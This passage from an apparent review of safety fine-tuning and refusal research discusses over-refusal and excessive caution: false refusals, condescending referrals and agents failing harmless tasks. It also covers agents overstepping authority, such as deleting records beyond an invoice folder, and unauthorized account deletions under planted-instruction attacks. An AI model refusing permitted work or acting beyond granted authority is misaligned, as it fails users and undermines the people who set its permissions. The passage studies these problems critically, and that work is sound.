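A thousand safety examples during fine-tuning worked better than ten thousand before it. When the customer data was harmless, the model in the last row also solved more GSM8K problems, 47.6% against about 41% to 43% for the others. However, this model started from the base model, while the others started from a safety-trained one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

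Ham and colleagues then added a teacher, a separate model with safety training. The teacher removes customer prompts whose activations point too far along its refusal direction. The new model also learns to match the teacher's full output probabilities on the safety examples. Averaged over the four levels of harmful data, harmful responses fell from 3.1% without the teacher to 0.9% with it, and GSM8K accuracy rose from 46.5% to 47.0%. The usual approach averaged 36.8% harmful responses and 39.3% accuracy, so most of the improvement over it came from mixing in safety data.

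The teacher's filter also wrongly removed 23% of the harmless general requests in AlpacaEval, compared with about 2% of the harmless GSM8K prompts. The main results don't include false refusals, which could easily rise when the new model learns from a teacher this cautious. Starting from the base model also suits a company with a narrow task better than one that wants to keep everything a finished chat model can do.

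### From chat to tool use

Models increasingly work as agents, using tools to edit files, send messages or make payments. Safety SFT for chat teaches a model when to refuse and when to answer, but an agent's safety also depends on how it carries out a request. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete last month's invoices from one folder. One agent deletes only those files, while another uses a tool with access to the whole account and deletes other records too. Both complied with a harmless request, so a test that records only refusal or compliance gives them the same score.

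Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, propose three separate requirements. An agent should accomplish what the user intended, stay within the authority the user granted, and not obey instructions that an attacker has planted in a document or website. They write the second requirement as

$$\text{auth}(a) \subseteq A$$

where $\text{auth}(a)$ is the authority that an action $a$ uses and $A$ is the authority the user granted. Refusing every task satisfies this condition but fails the first requirement. The agent with access to the whole account does the reverse.

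Li and Zhao cite figures showing that trained refusals can work badly in agents. Models trained to resist planted instructions failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless multi-step tasks, compared with 3% without that training. In one set of attacks, a trained model carried out unauthorized account deletions 78% of the time because the requests lacked the wording it had learned to reject. This resembles the keyword problem in chat, but the training targeted planted instructions, so the figures don't measure what safety SFT on harmful prompts would do.

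Training can make an agent's bad actions less likely. A developer can state the permissions in the system prompt and train the model on examples that use the narrowest suitable tool or ask the user first. Kutasov and colleagues' SFT experiments on Claude also show that training can clearly affect what an agent does. Li and Zhao therefore go too far when they conclude that training can't make actions safe, which they argue is because the text a model reads doesn't include what the user has authorized. But training can't rule out a bad action. A permission check outside the model can block the deletion of the whole account whatever the model outputs, and still let the agent delete the invoices.

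## How users judge the different responses

Users' reactions to refusals matter to developers because a refused user may rephrase the request, give up or switch to another model. Developers also train reward models on human ratings, which can change how a model refuses after SFT. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, the most detailed comparison of response types, Zheng and colleagues had 480 people rate five kinds of response to the same questions.

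### Five responses to a neutral question

GPT-4o wrote questions that sound neutral and gave each one a benign and a malicious motive. For example, either a camper or someone planning to burn evidence might ask how to make fire without matches. Six people judged each pairing of a question and a motive, and the researchers kept a question only if at least five agreed with the intended labels. This left 45 of the 280, from which they chose 20 for the study, five each on dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy.

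GPT-4o also wrote the responses. When the user asks for some classic jokes, the direct refusal only declines. The explained refusal adds that humour can offend people, and the redirection suggests classic comedy films. The partial answer says that humour often relies on wordplay and irony but contains no joke, while the full answer includes one. Unlike GPT-5's partial answer about the pyrogen, the partial answers in this study were deliberately vague and did not say they were leaving anything out.

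The participants were paid and lived in the United States. Each used four simulated chatbots, one per subject, and picked two topics per chatbot from a list of five. They imagined having a benign motive for one topic and a malicious motive for the other. They then read a prepared response on each topic and rated it from 1 to 7 on several scales. One group got full answers when the motive was benign and refusals when it was malicious, and the other group got the reverse. Everyone saw each of the four alternatives to a full answer once.

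The table shows how far the average rating of each response was from that of a full answer.

| Rating | Partial answer | Redirection | Explained refusal | Direct refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −1.42 | −2.79 | −3.08 | −3.68 |
| Satisfaction | −1.41 | −2.74 | −2.68 | −3.45 |
| Willingness to keep using it | −1.21 | −2.25 | −2.19 | −2.98 |
| Transparency | −0.94 | −1.77 | −1.10 | −2.63 |
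| Ethical appropriateness | −0.62 | −1.71 | −1.45 | −2.36 |
| Frustration | +1.11 | +2.27 | +2.31 | +2.85 |
| Disturbance | +0.26 | +1.10 | +1.20 | +1.58 |

On every scale, a partial answer lowered ratings less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Giving a reason made a refusal seem almost as transparent as a partial answer, but raised its helpfulness rating much less.

Participants may have liked partial answers partly because they didn't recognize them as refusals. When asked separately how far the chatbot had complied, they rated partial answers only 1.34 points below full ones, while they rated direct refusals 4.18 points below.

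### The effect of the user's motive

Averaged over all the responses, participants' motives made almost no difference to their ratings of ethical appropriateness, because the effects for different responses nearly cancel out. The type of response explained 22% of the variation in these ratings, and the motive explained 0.04%. The next table compares each group with participants who had a benign motive and got a full answer. Its figures are sums of coefficients from Zheng and colleagues' regression.

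| Response | Satisfaction, benign motive | Satisfaction, malicious motive | Appropriateness, benign motive | Appropriateness, malicious motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.31 |
| Partial answer | −1.56 | −1.58 | −0.66 | −0.87 |
| Redirection | −3.01 | −2.80 | −2.02 | −1.72 |
| Explained refusal | −3.16 | −2.54 | −1.92 | −1.28 |
| Direct refusal | −3.94 | −3.28 | −3.05 | −1.97 |

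When people had a malicious motive for asking, they rated full answers as slightly less appropriate and direct refusals as about a point more appropriate, but they still preferred a partial answer.

Zheng and colleagues conclude the opposite, that participants with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals. They base this on individual terms in the regression, which also has a term for whether the response suited the motive. In this experiment, the response and the motive together determine the value of that term, so the regression can't separate the terms, and only their sums are meaningful.

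### What reward models prefer

Zheng and colleagues also tested which responses models give and which ones reward models score highest. They sent nine models their 45 questions and 440 requests from CASE-Bench, which sound harmful but can be harmless in context. When the prompt included a malicious motive, partial answers were the rarest of the four alternatives to a full answer. The GPT-4 models used direct refusals most, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet used redirections most. Refusals that give no reason have since become less common. In the 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues, only GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models mostly refused without giving a reason, and all three are older than most of the other models tested.

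Zheng and colleagues used five reward models that developers commonly train with, plus GPT-4o as a judge. The table shows how many of these six ranked the partial answer last of the five responses, and how many ranked it above the other three alternatives to a full answer.

| Prompts | Motive given | Partial answer last | Partial answer best of the four alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral questions | none | 1 | 3 |
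| | benign | 1 | 4 |
| | malicious | 4 | 1 |
| CASE-Bench | none | 4 | 0 |
| | benign | 4 | 0 |
| | malicious | 4 | 0 |

Partial answers were often the least favoured alternative when the request sounded harmful or the motive was malicious. But most of the six liked partial answers to neutral questions when the motive was benign, although Zheng and colleagues describe them as often the least favoured in every condition.

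Reinforcement learning with such a reward model can undo or strengthen a style that SFT taught. A penalty usually keeps the model close to the SFT version, as in the training that Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, describe. If $\beta$ is the strength of this penalty and $r$ is the reward, the ideal result for two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt is

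$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(b)} \; e^{(r(a) - r(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose that after SFT a model gives a partial answer 80% of the time and a direct refusal 20% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, a reward model that scores the direct refusal one point higher would cut partial answers to about 35%. If it scored the partial answer one point higher instead, their share would rise to about 97%. A style that the SFT model almost never produces is hard to reinforce.

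Training with a reward for safety alone can also make a model redirect users less often, since a direct refusal is just as safe and needs no alternative. Kim and Kumar add harmless prompts, with a reward for helpfulness, to keep the model from resorting to strict refusals.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that reward models' preferences partly explain why partial answers are rare. This is plausible, but they didn't train a model with any of these rewards, and companies don't usually publish the reward models behind their chatbots.

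### Repeated refusals and real conversations

Giving a reason may help less when refusals are frequent. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 responses each to factual questions. Depending on the group, zero, two or four of the responses were refusals. These refusals were about a lack of knowledge, not harm. With two refusals, adding a short reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. The reasons were stock clauses about missing or conflicting information, so more specific ones might have helped more when refusals were frequent.

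Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. People can therefore be more satisfied with a response that they consider worse.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs of real conversations with 15 models to compare how often users sent another message after a model refused a request and after the same model answered a nearly identical one. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

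On one version of GPT-4 Turbo, terse refusals lowered the rate by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6. This agrees with the ratings, although the model may have given terse and long refusals to different kinds of prompt.

However, users who continue a conversation aren't necessarily satisfied. In a set of risky conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. Training a model to keep users talking could therefore reward refusals that lead users to try again.

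### Refusals in mental health conversations

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Survey respondents read descriptions of real refusals and rated their effects on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' 4.07, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small. Across both groups, respondents rated the long-term effects higher (4.07) than the immediate ones (3.49).

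The interviews support Zheng and colleagues' finding about direct refusals, which some users found shaming. But they cast doubt on vague partial answers. One regular user preferred an obvious refusal to a soft one because boilerplate in an apparently normal reply made it hard to tell what was happening. An experiment participant who reads only one response has little chance to notice this problem.

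Referrals also got a mixed reception. When one man mentioned that alcohol tired him more as he got older, the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and he should speak to a doctor. He found this infantilizing. Another user worried that calling a crisis line could bring the police to the door. The professionals generally supported referrals because they thought a chatbot's own advice was too risky in a crisis. One user who had been angry at a referral later decided that ChatGPT had been right. He lived ten minutes from a crisis centre, so he could act on the advice.

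Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal themselves, and the survey's examples came from news reports and Reddit, where people tend to share bad experiences. The study is therefore better at identifying problems than at showing how common they are.

A chatbot's response after a user rejects a referral may matter as much as the referral itself. California has required companion chatbots to refer users with suicidal thoughts to crisis services since January 2026. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) points out that current laws and evaluation frameworks don't specify how a chatbot should respond if the user declines. An SFT dataset of single prompts paired with single responses also omits this part of the conversation.

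### What ratings can settle

User ratings are good evidence of which equally safe responses people prefer, but they don't show whether a response is safe. Zheng and colleagues screened all their responses for harmful content, and most of their questions could safely have been answered in full. For example, explaining "How do vaccines work?" does no harm even if the user plans to lie about vaccines. The study therefore mostly shows how to make refusals of harmless questions less annoying. On prompts with potential for harm, Uppaal and colleagues found that more than half of high-level answers were unsafe, a problem that satisfied users would have no reason to report.

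The assigned motives are another weakness. A participant who imagines being a blackmailer loses nothing when the chatbot declines, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't confirm that people stayed in role. A real blackmailer would presumably be happiest with complete instructions, so their satisfaction shouldn't count in favour of a response. For people in distress, unlike paid participants, a refusal can confirm their feeling that nobody wants to help.

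A refusal can be right for these users even if they dislike it, as with the man who came to accept his referral. It would be better to measure whether people find help and are safer weeks later, but none of these studies followed them for that long. Expert ratings of the responses are a partial substitute. Ratings from a judge model are a weaker one, since the judge that Barmina and colleagues used for PsychoSafe scored psychological quality 0.56 points higher than one human rater and 0.94 points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

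### Choosing a response for each kind of harm

Zheng and colleagues covered four subjects but reported the effect of each response type only as an average across them, so choosing a style for each harm category takes a good deal of judgement. Li and colleagues' data on what current models do in each category helps show where a change might be worthwhile.

- **Ambiguous technical questions:** a partial answer or a redirection is the natural choice, provided that an expert has checked what it reveals. It should say openly that it leaves something out, which may cost some satisfaction at first but avoids the confusion that regular users described.
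- **Medical, legal and financial advice:** many of these requests need an ordinary answer. Where the purpose is unclear, the users whom Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing.
- **Suicide and self-harm:** about 40% of the refusals in Li and colleagues' sample expressed disapproval of the request. The response should set a clear limit without blame and offer a choice of services the person can realistically use. The training data should also include conversations in which the user turns the referral down.
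- **Sexual crimes and serious violence:** a short, plain refusal is enough, perhaps with one sentence about the harm, and the requester's satisfaction deserves little weight. In 23% of refusals about sexual crimes, models expressed empathy or concern for the user. Some responses to sexual and violent requests implied that the user might be mentally ill. A helpline number could be useful to some of these people, but a guess about their mental state can sound like an accusation.
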